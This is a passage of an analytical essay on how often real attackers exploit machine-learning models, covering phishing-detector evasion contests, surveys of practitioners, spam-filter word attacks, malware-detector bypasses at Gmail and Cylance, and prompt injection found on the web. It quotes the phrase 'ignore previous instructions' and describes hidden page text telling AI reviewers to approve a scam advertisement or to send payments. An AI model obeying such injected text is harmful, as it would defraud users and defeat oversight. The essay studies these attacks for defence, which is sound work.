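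Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Academic papers commonly compare attacks by their number of queries, which clearly doesn't measure total effort. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who made their last submission on day 42, whereas the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. The fourth team probably automated most of its attack, so it may have spent the least effort despite making the most queries.

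The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that. After seeing a rival succeed with only a few hundred queries, they relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. This shows that skilled people can fool commercial detectors without a gradient, and that they will choose a method to suit the scoring. A contest that scored working hours instead of queries might have produced different attacks.

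Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63 per cent ran their tests on images, 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20 per cent experimented on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues stressed that the individual papers were sound. But because the research concentrated on images, a lack of evidence about other attacks partly reflects a lack of research on them.

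### What practitioners reported

Surveys of the people who run these models give a different kind of evidence. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. One analyst, whose main worries were malware and targeted phishing, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.)

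That survey is now dated, since the interviews took place before language models were widely used. Even in 2020 it was weak evidence about attackers. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the tools to secure their models. Most of their security engineers couldn't detect an attack on a model, so they might truthfully report no attacks after suffering several.

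In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners what outsiders could reach, which is a better question than what practitioners feared. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI answered questions about who could see or change their training data, query their models and read the results. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks.

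All six attacks were possible somewhere, though some much more often than others. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1 per cent of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6 per cent. They had the access needed to steal a model by querying it in 35.3 per cent, and to test whether a particular record was in the training data in 37.3 per cent. Only 6.6 per cent of practitioners said their training data was open to outsiders, which limits direct poisoning. In 4.7 per cent of cases outsiders could also submit inputs, which they would need to do to exploit a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data that later triggers a chosen answer. The sixth attack, inferring general properties of the training data, requires access to the model itself, which 7.7 per cent made public.

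The results support the complaint that researchers assume attackers can do too much. Most poisoning papers, for example, assumed that attackers control 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but few practitioners got that share of their data from public sources. Several used no public data, and many used much more than 30 per cent. The figures on queries need more careful interpretation.

| Queries an outsider may send | Practitioners' answers | Black-box evasion papers needing this many |
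|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues point out that the attacks in most papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and that few real products set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a product that allows 5,000 or has no limit. The last three groups that gave an answer add up to about 24 per cent of the products, and these allow at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks. So the typical product allows too few queries for these attacks, but a substantial minority allows enough.

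The survey measures the opportunity to attack, not how often attacks happen. It covers only what the general public can reach, and an employee or a customer may have more access. The practitioners volunteered through professional networks and social media, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

### How far the evidence reaches

The phishing study would have missed the most successful attacks because its pages came from those the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had achieved the goal of making the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts. The pages that won the 2021 contest all scored below 0.1, so a detector that sorted pages by its own confidence might well have let them through without review. Incident databases are similarly incomplete, because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

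Later papers don't necessarily fill that gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats a point from earlier work by Apruzzese that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It does give sensible reasons to expect few such attacks in its field, since outsiders normally can't see an intrusion detector's parameters or send it test queries.

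Simple tricks may also be enough only because the defences are weak. In a public discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detectors. That is a good reason for a company to fix the common problems first, but it doesn't show that attackers will keep using the same methods afterwards. He added that calculating an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark. If so, a criminal group could build the tool once and use it many times, if easier attacks had become difficult enough to justify the work.

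If better defences stopped a blurred logo from working, the attacker might try another picture rather than turn to gradient attacks. The absence of gradients is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker may find the same flaws in a model without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of the model that identifies file types for Gmail, notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones.

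The evidence up to 2023 suggests that attackers did exploit models' mistakes, mostly with simple methods that differed from those in academic benchmarks. This supports critics of research on small pixel changes, but not the stronger claim that attackers don't attack the model.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Prompt injection makes it easy to attack the model itself. The attacker only has to write an instruction in ordinary language, without gradients or knowledge of the model's parameters. If attackers prefer the easiest method, as the critics of robustness research say, we should expect them to use prompt injection.

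Attackers have started to exploit models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, which scan internet-connected computers, brought the total to more than 15,000 injections.

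Most of these injections were not attempts at theft. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had inserted 81 per cent of the injections themselves. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common wording told the model to return random numbers. Site owners were apparently copying one another, since 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all cases.

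The injections also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure. These rates were low partly because the models resisted and partly because the attackers made little effort. The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried succeeded far more often. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can put one instruction on a page that thousands of models will read.

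Google searched several versions of the same archive and published similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations and attempts to keep AI systems away. It also found a few instructions to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of these instructions looked like experiments by individual site owners. Injections in its malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. It expects more attacks because AI systems have become more valuable targets and because attackers can use AI agents to reduce their costs. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint reported live injections in the same week.

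Both archive searches began with known phrases, so they would miss an attacker who used new or disguised wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and neither search could cover private email. As with the phishing pages, the method is best at finding crude attacks, so its results don't rule out more sophisticated ones.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, describes more clearly criminal attempts. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. In December 2025 the group found a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it, with a claim that a compliance team had already validated it. Other pages were designed to make agents send payments or destroy data. Unit 42 knew of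 no confirmed case in which the trick had worked on a live advertising checker, so the report is evidence of attackers' intentions but not of their success.

These attempts weaken the argument that attackers will bypass the model because fooling it is too much trouble. They don't all require the same defence. A monitor can block a payment that the user never requested, but the advertising checker only answers "approved" or "rejected", and it is allowed to give either answer. The company could remove invisible text before the model reads the advertisement, or send doubtful advertisements to a person, but no rule about permitted actions would identify this approval as wrong.

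## Evidence from spam filtering

No outside rule can confirm that a spam filter has classified a message correctly, but the mail service also has data on which machine sent the message, how many other messages that machine sent and how the recipients reacted. Researchers have measured attacks on the text model and the money spammers make with the other defences in place.

### How innocent words change a score

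Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past honest mail. A message containing the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ then gets the score

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{honest})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{honest})}$$

The first term of the score reflects how common spam is overall. Each word raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. The service blocks the message if the score is above a threshold.

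Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero. Suppose also that the service blocks a message when the odds of spam are above 9 to 1, which is a score above 2.20. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of honest mail containing it | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.4% | +3.00 |
| discount | 10% | 2% | +1.61 |
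| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| agenda | 0.5% | 2.5% | −1.61 |

A message with "pills" and "discount" scores 4.61, or odds of 100 to 1 that it is spam, and the service blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 3.00, and the service still blocks it. If he also adds "agenda", the score falls to 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1, and the message gets through with the advertisement intact.

### How many words a spammer needs

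Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tried this on two filters trained on nearly half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters so that they wrongly blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail, then counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

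Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, apparently because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words that were much more common in public texts, such as news articles, than in spam worked well for getting messages past the filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them did better still. He could start with a message that was only just blocked, add one word at a time, and keep the words that got it through.

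| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose words from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test words and keep the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it was easier to fool for an attacker who could send it test messages. It gave some innocent words very large weights, so adding a few of them was enough to get spam through. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) reports an attack on a smaller public dataset that needed only one added word. That word raised the share of spam that naive Bayes missed from 19 to 50 per cent on average, although the results varied widely between runs.

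Sending test messages uses some of the spammer's resources. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 of them to get 10 million advertisements through, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining was an effective remedy. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63 and almost 100 per cent. After retraining on a sample that included attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. But the simulated spammer kept using the same word lists afterwards. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" a service can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their experiment therefore supports responding quickly, but provides little evidence about whether a fixed model can resist a spammer who adapts.

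### Filters designed for the attack

Dalvi and colleagues built a filter designed to catch spam that has been disguised. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that a spammer could most easily have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. They tested it on mail from a linguistics mailing list that included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of these when they were undisguised. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

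The spammer in these tests didn't know that the service had replaced the ordinary filter, so his behavior matched the new filter's assumptions exactly. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adjusting, the two never settled on fixed strategies. The filter began to treat the words the spammer used as signs of spam, so he stopped using them. The filter then began to treat those words as innocent again, and he went back to them.

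*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a filter that can't give any word a negative weight, so padding a message with extra words can never lower its score, even if the spammer knows which words look most innocent. In the example above, "meeting" and "agenda" would have no effect on the score. But the filter can no longer use words as evidence that a message is legitimate, and the spammer can still misspell "pills" or write a different advertisement. The paper claims only that spammers would have to work harder to produce new spam. Still, this form of model robustness addresses something real spammers do, and a laboratory can define it without knowing what they sell.

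Other filters use multiple-instance learning, which treats a message as a collection of parts, so innocent text in one part doesn't necessarily cancel out an advertisement in another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews work in which such filters withstood padding better than naive Bayes and two other common methods.

### Checking the sender

A mail service can avoid some of this contest by judging the sender as well as the words. Three standards help it establish who the sender is. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail. DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain the reader sees matches the one that passed these tests, and lets the domain's owner ask other services to reject mail that fails.

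These standards make it hard to send mail that appears to come from a bank's own domain. A spammer can still register a domain and sign his mail correctly, but the service can then reliably link the mail to that domain's record. If he ruins the record, he has to get another domain.

Services also keep records on individual machines. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied how well this worked against Storm, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control (a botnet). The team ran eight of the machines that relayed the operator's orders and checked the computers receiving those orders against a public blacklist of known spam sources. Of the 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on the blacklist at some point. Most of those were on it before the team saw them receive any orders, and half of those added later were added within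 an hour and a half.

Most mail domains accepted less spam from a computer after it was blacklisted, although some of the drop may have come from filters learning the spam's wording. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence. Kanich and colleagues also say that blacklists drove spammers to build botnets, because they needed machines without a bad record.

Sending limits increase the number of machines or accounts a spammer needs. The 31,348 computers in Storm's campaign for an online pharmacy were given an average of about 11,000 addresses each to spam. If each could have sent only 1,000 messages, the operator would have needed about eleven times as many computers. The computers sent mail straight to the recipients' servers, so limits on webmail accounts wouldn't have stopped them. Each computer first checked whether it could reach an outside mail server, and sent no spam if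 it couldn't. An internet provider that blocks such connections from home customers can therefore stop a hijacked computer from spamming without reading its messages.

User reports help with both kinds of defence, since the service can use them to decide which senders to distrust and to retrain the filter. A spammer who reaches many inboxes therefore makes his next campaign harder. The reports aren't fully reliable because, as Lowd and Meek point out, people mislabel messages by accident or on purpose, or disagree about what spam is.

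### What Google's figures measure

Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75 per cent. From February 2024 Google also required bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, to authenticate their mail properly, offer one-click unsubscribing, and keep reports of spam below a set rate. Google counts all mail from the same primary domain towards the 5,000, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing its mail between subdomains.

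Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's first-year figures, which *Forbes* had reported. Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in the result. Google tightened enforcement from November 2025 and, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, may temporarily or permanently reject mail that breaks the rules.

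These figures show that senders responded to the rules, but they don't measure spam. Some of the missing messages were probably legitimate mail that senders had started to authenticate. Kumaran says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so even if all 265 billion had been spam, they would equal only about 18 days of blocked mail.

The closest Google comes to measuring harm is a count of the scams that users report. Users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Wen credits the security features that Gmail had introduced over the year, including a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. The sender rules came into force during the same year, so the drop can't be credited to the security features or the rules alone.

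Wen also says that the language model alone blocks 20 per cent more spam than before, but doesn't give the baseline. Google already claimed in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, so the total blocked could hardly have risen by 20 per cent. The figure may refer to a particular type of spam or to one part of the filter. Neither Kumaran nor Wen breaks the improvement down by layer.

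The Storm study shows why such a breakdown would be difficult even with good data. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the botnet's address lists. None of the pharmacy spam reached the inbox of a Hotmail account, and about 1 message in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox. But Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail outright, while Gmail accepted much of it and then sorted it into the spam folder. A layer that seems to stop little spam in one service may stop most of the spam in another, simply because it comes earlier.

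### What a fall in delivery does to profit

Kanich and colleagues replaced the links in the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam with links to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, the computers they observed tried to send 347.6 million messages. Mail servers accepted about 24 per cent of the messages, 10,522 people visited the shop, and 28 reached the purchase page. If all 28 had bought something, the campaign would have brought in $2,731.88.

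The spammer probably kept about half of that, roughly $1,366, and the shop's owners kept the rest. Hiring someone to send the messages at the quoted price of just under $80 per million would have cost more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the campaign themselves, since hired delivery would have been profitable only at about a twentieth of that price.

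Let $N$ be the number of messages sent, in millions, and $k$ the cost of sending a million. Let $d$ be the share of messages delivered, relative to the level in 2008. Storm's spammer earned about $3.93 per million messages, so

$$\text{profit} = N\,(3.93\,d - k)$$

Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost to run. If $k$ was $2, better filtering would have affected the same campaign like this:

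| Delivery compared with 2008 | Income | Cost of sending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,366 | $695 | $671 |
| 25% lower | $1,024 | $695 | $329 |
| 50% lower | $683 | $695 | −$12 |

A 25 per cent fall in delivery would have halved the profit. The spammer could have recovered nearly all of the lost profit by sending twice as many messages, if he could find enough new addresses with the same response rate. Filtering therefore tends to increase the volume of spam until each message costs more to send than it earns. If blacklists and sending limits had also raised the cost to $3 per million, the same 25 per cent fall would have left him with a loss however many messages he sent. So a filter and a sending limit can together end a campaign that neither would have ended alone.

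The example shows how the costs interact, but it can't predict what would happen to spammers today. Kanich and colleagues strongly warn against using their conversion rate in other contexts. Even for this campaign, the rate could easily have been a third lower or higher by chance, because it is based on only 28 sales.

### Hosts and banks

Spammers also rely on businesses, such as hosting companies, that have nothing to do with reading mail. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered over the following months as the botnets' operators found other hosts.

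Payment services were harder to replace. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software they examined. A spammer can buy another domain in minutes, but a shop that loses its bank has to persuade another to accept its business. Neither measure depends on how well a filter classifies messages, so both work against spam that fools every model.

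### Why services still read the message

Sender checks can miss a spammer who takes over an honest person's account, because the spammer's messages pass authentication and benefit from the account's good record, at least until recipients complain. In such cases, the service has to judge the messages by their content or by a sudden change in how the account behaves.

Google has therefore kept working on the text model. In 2023 it released RETVec, a program that converts text into numbers for a classifier. Google trained it to give a misspelt word, or one with look-alike characters, nearly the same numbers as the correct spelling. Google reported that using RETVec raised the spam detection rate of Gmail's classifier by 38 per cent and reduced its false alarms by 19.4 per cent. Google already had authentication, reputation records and user reports, so its work on RETVec suggests that it didn't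 regard them as substitutes for a robust model. The drop in false alarms also shows that a robust model need not be less accurate on honest mail.

Language models make the text of a message harder to judge. Lowd and Meek warned in their original study that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences, which a filter that looks for lists of unrelated words would miss. Language models also make it easy to word every message differently, which Storm's operators did with templates and lists of interchangeable phrases. But these models don't give a spammer more machines or a domain with a good record, so the sender checks lose less of their value than the text filter does.

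Even a model that understood every message perfectly would not be enough to stop spam, because whether a message is spam doesn't depend on its text alone. The same newsletter is welcome to someone who signed up for it and spam to someone who didn't. Google's unsubscribe rule and its limit on spam reports address this by relying on what recipients want.

Whether a robust model is necessary depends on the kind of spam. A model that was easy to fool could still be useful against mass advertising, because the service retrained it and the other defences made each attempt cost the spammer something. This reasoning applies only to spammers who send in bulk. A fraudster who writes a single message to a company's accounts clerk sends too little to reach a sending limit or appear on a blacklist, and one reply may pay for all his work. If he writes from a hijacked account, the content of the message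 may be the only evidence the service has.

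## Evidence from malware detection

A fraudulent email only has to persuade its reader, but a malicious program has to run on the victim's computer and do something harmful. This gives defenders more options, because they can inspect the file, watch what it does, and repair the damage if they fail to detect the program in time. Attackers also have more freedom, because they don't have to keep their changes to the program small.

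### What an attacker may change

Image researchers limit the attacker to small changes so that the picture still shows the same thing to a person. A program, however, is malware if it does harm when it runs, whatever its bytes look like. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, which Milad Nasr, Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues published in October 2025, notes that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it still works, and that changing 100 bytes isn't necessarily more conspicuous than changing ten.

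For malware, the permitted set $\Delta$ should therefore contain every change that leaves the harm intact. These changes can be any size, but the set excludes most random edits, because changing even one byte without adjusting the rest usually breaks a program. *Tarallo* (2025), a paper on evading detectors that examine behaviour, describes a further restriction. These detectors convert a program into a list of the requests it makes to the operating system, and many possible lists don't correspond to any working program. Suppose a detector gives a password stealer a high score because it uses the network. An attacker trying only to lower the score might remove the network connection, but then the program couldn't send him the passwords.

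These differences make it hard to transfer proofs of robustness from images to malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that most methods that guarantee robustness assume the attacker makes only a small change to the input, and a malware author has no reason to keep changes small.

### Signatures, classifiers and behaviour

Antivirus companies keep the details of their products secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, inferred from company documents that a typical Windows product has three layers of detection:

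- Signatures are byte patterns taken from known malware. The product checks a file against them in hundredths of a second, and a list of known harmless files prevents some false alarms.
- A learned classifier scores the contents and structure of a file without running it, in a fraction of a second.
- Behaviour analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does, often for several seconds. Some malware detects the isolation and behaves innocently until it gets out.

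Many companies also sell tools that record activity on each computer so that, after an infection, staff can find the intruder and intervene.

Ponte and colleagues built 37 versions of a system with the three detection layers and attacked them with altered copies of 700 malicious programs. In the most robust version, signatures alone stopped about 75 per cent of the attacks if the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25 per cent if he did. Products often store their signatures on customers' computers, so a determined attacker may well know them.

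Signatures did surprisingly well, since altered files are supposed to be what they miss. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests why. In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) found that the content an attack added to a file sometimes matched a signature that the original file had not. The layered system's extra robustness didn't come from behaviour analysis. This was disappointing, because behaviour analysis ought to have caught alterations that were meant to fool the classifier without changing the program's behaviour.

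The 2026 experiments also show how saving time can weaken a layered system. The most robust version ran every file that the classifier labelled harmless and analysed its behaviour, which took at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions skipped this last layer whenever the classifier was confident. One detected about 96 per cent of ordinary malware with about 1 per cent false alarms, but an attacker could avoid its behaviour analysis by making the classifier confident that a file was harmless. The behaviour analysis also stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it. The researchers had trained it on only the 3,373 files that were difficult for the earlier layers to classify.

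These results probably overstate how well the layered systems resist attack. Ponte and colleagues didn't try to fool the behaviour layer directly, because they knew of no stable public tools for doing so. They also didn't design attacks against the whole system, because running every trial file would have taken too long. However, their behaviour layer used an emulator, a program that imitates Windows, and a commercial product may record behaviour more fully.

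A layered product also needs a rule for files that crash its analysis. The *SLIFER* experiments supported treating a file as harmless if no layer could analyse it, because the alternative caused far too many false alarms. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the product would refuse such files. That principle suits a system that knows which actions it has permitted, but an antivirus product has to let people run programs it has never seen. A file that reliably crashes the analysis may therefore get through.

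### A file-type model in Gmail

Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDF documents. Google doesn't run every advanced scanner on every file because that would be too slow and use too much computing power.

Magika is Google's open-source neural network for identifying file types. Google reported that Magika's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was 12 per cent higher than that of the earlier rules. As a result, 11 per cent more files reached the specialised scanners for malicious documents.

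Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious, and its developers had said they didn't design it to resist attack. But if it misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. The version in Gmail had the same parameters as the public one, so anyone could download the public model and use it to design attacks on Gmail's.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. Changing 5 bytes fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time when the files did not have to keep working. They then took seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, and allowed only changes that kept each file valid. Under this restriction, the attack needed 13 bytes to succeed 90 per cent of the time, and it always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes changed. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of any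 file, so 13 bytes are just under 1 per cent of its input.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of altered files that Magika misclassified, not the share of malware that got through Gmail. The only evidence on Gmail is a single end-to-end test. For that test, the team used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that signatures wouldn't stop it. Gmail also refuses files whose names end in ".exe", and it seems to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever type Magika assigns. The researchers had to avoid these rules, and an older kind of file-type check, before Magika's mistake made any difference.

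Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that the team controlled. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim would have to restore the extension first, and people may be less willing to open a file without one. This one success proves that the route existed, but it is little evidence of how many criminals could have used it or how many victims would have opened the file.

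### The defences Google tried

The team then looked for a private version of Magika that would withstand attacks built on the public version. They assumed the attacker had the public code, could collect similar data and could train substitute models, but couldn't see the private model's parameters.

They began by retraining the model from a different random starting point. An attacker who trained one substitute and changed 10 bytes then succeeded 35 per cent of the time. But an attack that fools several substitutes at once is more likely to fool the private model, and the success rate rose towards that of the original attack as the attacker trained more substitutes. Changing the private model's architecture made attacks harder to transfer, but attackers regained much of the lost success rate by varying the architectures of their substitutes.

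Next, the private model examined slightly different parts of each file, at secret positions. This was more effective against a single substitute model, but an attacker who trained thousands of them could still succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. He needed fewer substitutes if he first sent the private model test files to work out these positions.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered files more. Without it, the model identified 99 per cent of these files correctly. Training against 10-byte changes reduced this to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte changes to below 90 per cent. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. The team computed its training attacks against the public model, whereas standard adversarial training computes them against the model being trained, so the results don't show how well the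 standard method would have worked. But the loss of accuracy was reason enough for Gmail to look for a different defence.

Another method trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This reduced accuracy only slightly and hindered an attacker who used only the public model. But when the attacker trained more substitute models by the same method, the attacks transferred to the private model again.

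The defence that Google deployed transforms the bytes with a secret key before the model receives them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally scrambles data over many rounds. One round changes the input enough to defeat most attacks designed for a different key, but leaves patterns that a model trained with the right key can learn. More rounds made the model much less accurate. In the team's test, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The transformation adds less than a microsecond per file.

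This protection works only while Google keeps the key secret. Somebody who obtained the key and the model could calculate an attack much as before, so the model's robustness now depends on ordinary system security, in particular where Google stores the key and who can read it. The key is still a better secret than the parameters of a retrained model, because an attacker can train a similar model without knowing those parameters, but his substitute won't use the right key. If the key leaked, Google could choose another and retrain.

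An attacker without the key might still find a file that worked by sending enough test files and observing the results, so limits on repeated attempts matter here too. The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because a malware author can change 500 bytes about as easily as 50. The defended model also sometimes failed when they changed many bytes at random. The 20 per cent figure is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't predict how often a criminal would succeed.

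### Two readings of the Gmail case

Supporters of robust models can point out that Magika had become part of Gmail's trusted computing base, though nobody had built it for that role. An owner who reviewed only the models that give security verdicts would have missed Magika. Raff and colleagues called white-box attacks impractical because anyone with such access to a model would have better options, but an attacker could get that access to Magika just by downloading it, because it was public. The rules around Magika left a gap, and the researchers closed it by changing the model and its input.

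A security engineer would reply that Magika was dangerous only because Gmail used its answer to choose which scanner a file received, and because Google used the public parameters in its product. For files with an extension, the rules already made Magika's mistakes less important. Google could also have sent files without a recognised extension to several scanners, which would have taken more computation but made a single wrong answer less harmful. The deployed defence works mainly by hiding information from the attacker.

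The engineer's account explains more of what went wrong, but the model's robustness still matters. Gmail can't practically run every scanner on every file, so some component has to choose which ones to run, and an attacker will try to influence that choice. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues had a modest goal that fits this situation. They wanted to make the model harder to attack until it was "no longer the weakest link", and they accepted that it would still have flaws.

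### Cylance and the customer's computer

Google can keep its key on its own servers, but Cylance's antivirus program runs on customers' computers, where an attacker can reverse-engineer it. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber fooled the program's classifier with text from trusted software.

Their trick worked on a large share of malware. Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass* reported success with all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and with 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an independent security notice, put the success rate at about 85 per cent, and at 50 per cent in Cylance's own tests. According to the notice, an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate, because he wouldn't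 have to rewrite the malware.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. Three days later, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features from a file, adjusted the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It corrected the scoring on its own servers first and sent the update to customers' computers over the following days.

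BlackBerry also listed the product's other protections, which included controls on memory, scripts and connected devices, and separate services for responding to an intrusion. This is a fair point about system security, since a file that passes the classifier hasn't necessarily done any harm. But the company didn't say how many of the altered files these protections would have stopped. It also didn't rely on them alone, since all three of its changes were to the classifier or the software that feeds it.

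Outsiders doubted that the changes went far enough. The CERT Coordination Center expected them to block the text Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that an attacker could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy of Skylight said that a real solution would require choosing new features that rely much less on text, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. Makers of traditional antivirus software, he said, can just send out a new signature.

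A classifier that ignored signs that a file was harmless would have resisted this trick, just as the spam filter without negative weights resists padding. But Cylance had added its list of trusted software to prevent false alarms, and would have needed another way to prevent them. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to install the update and to check downloads on the network or mail server. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside their models, and to test the models against known attack tools.

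### Classifiers trained on altered malware

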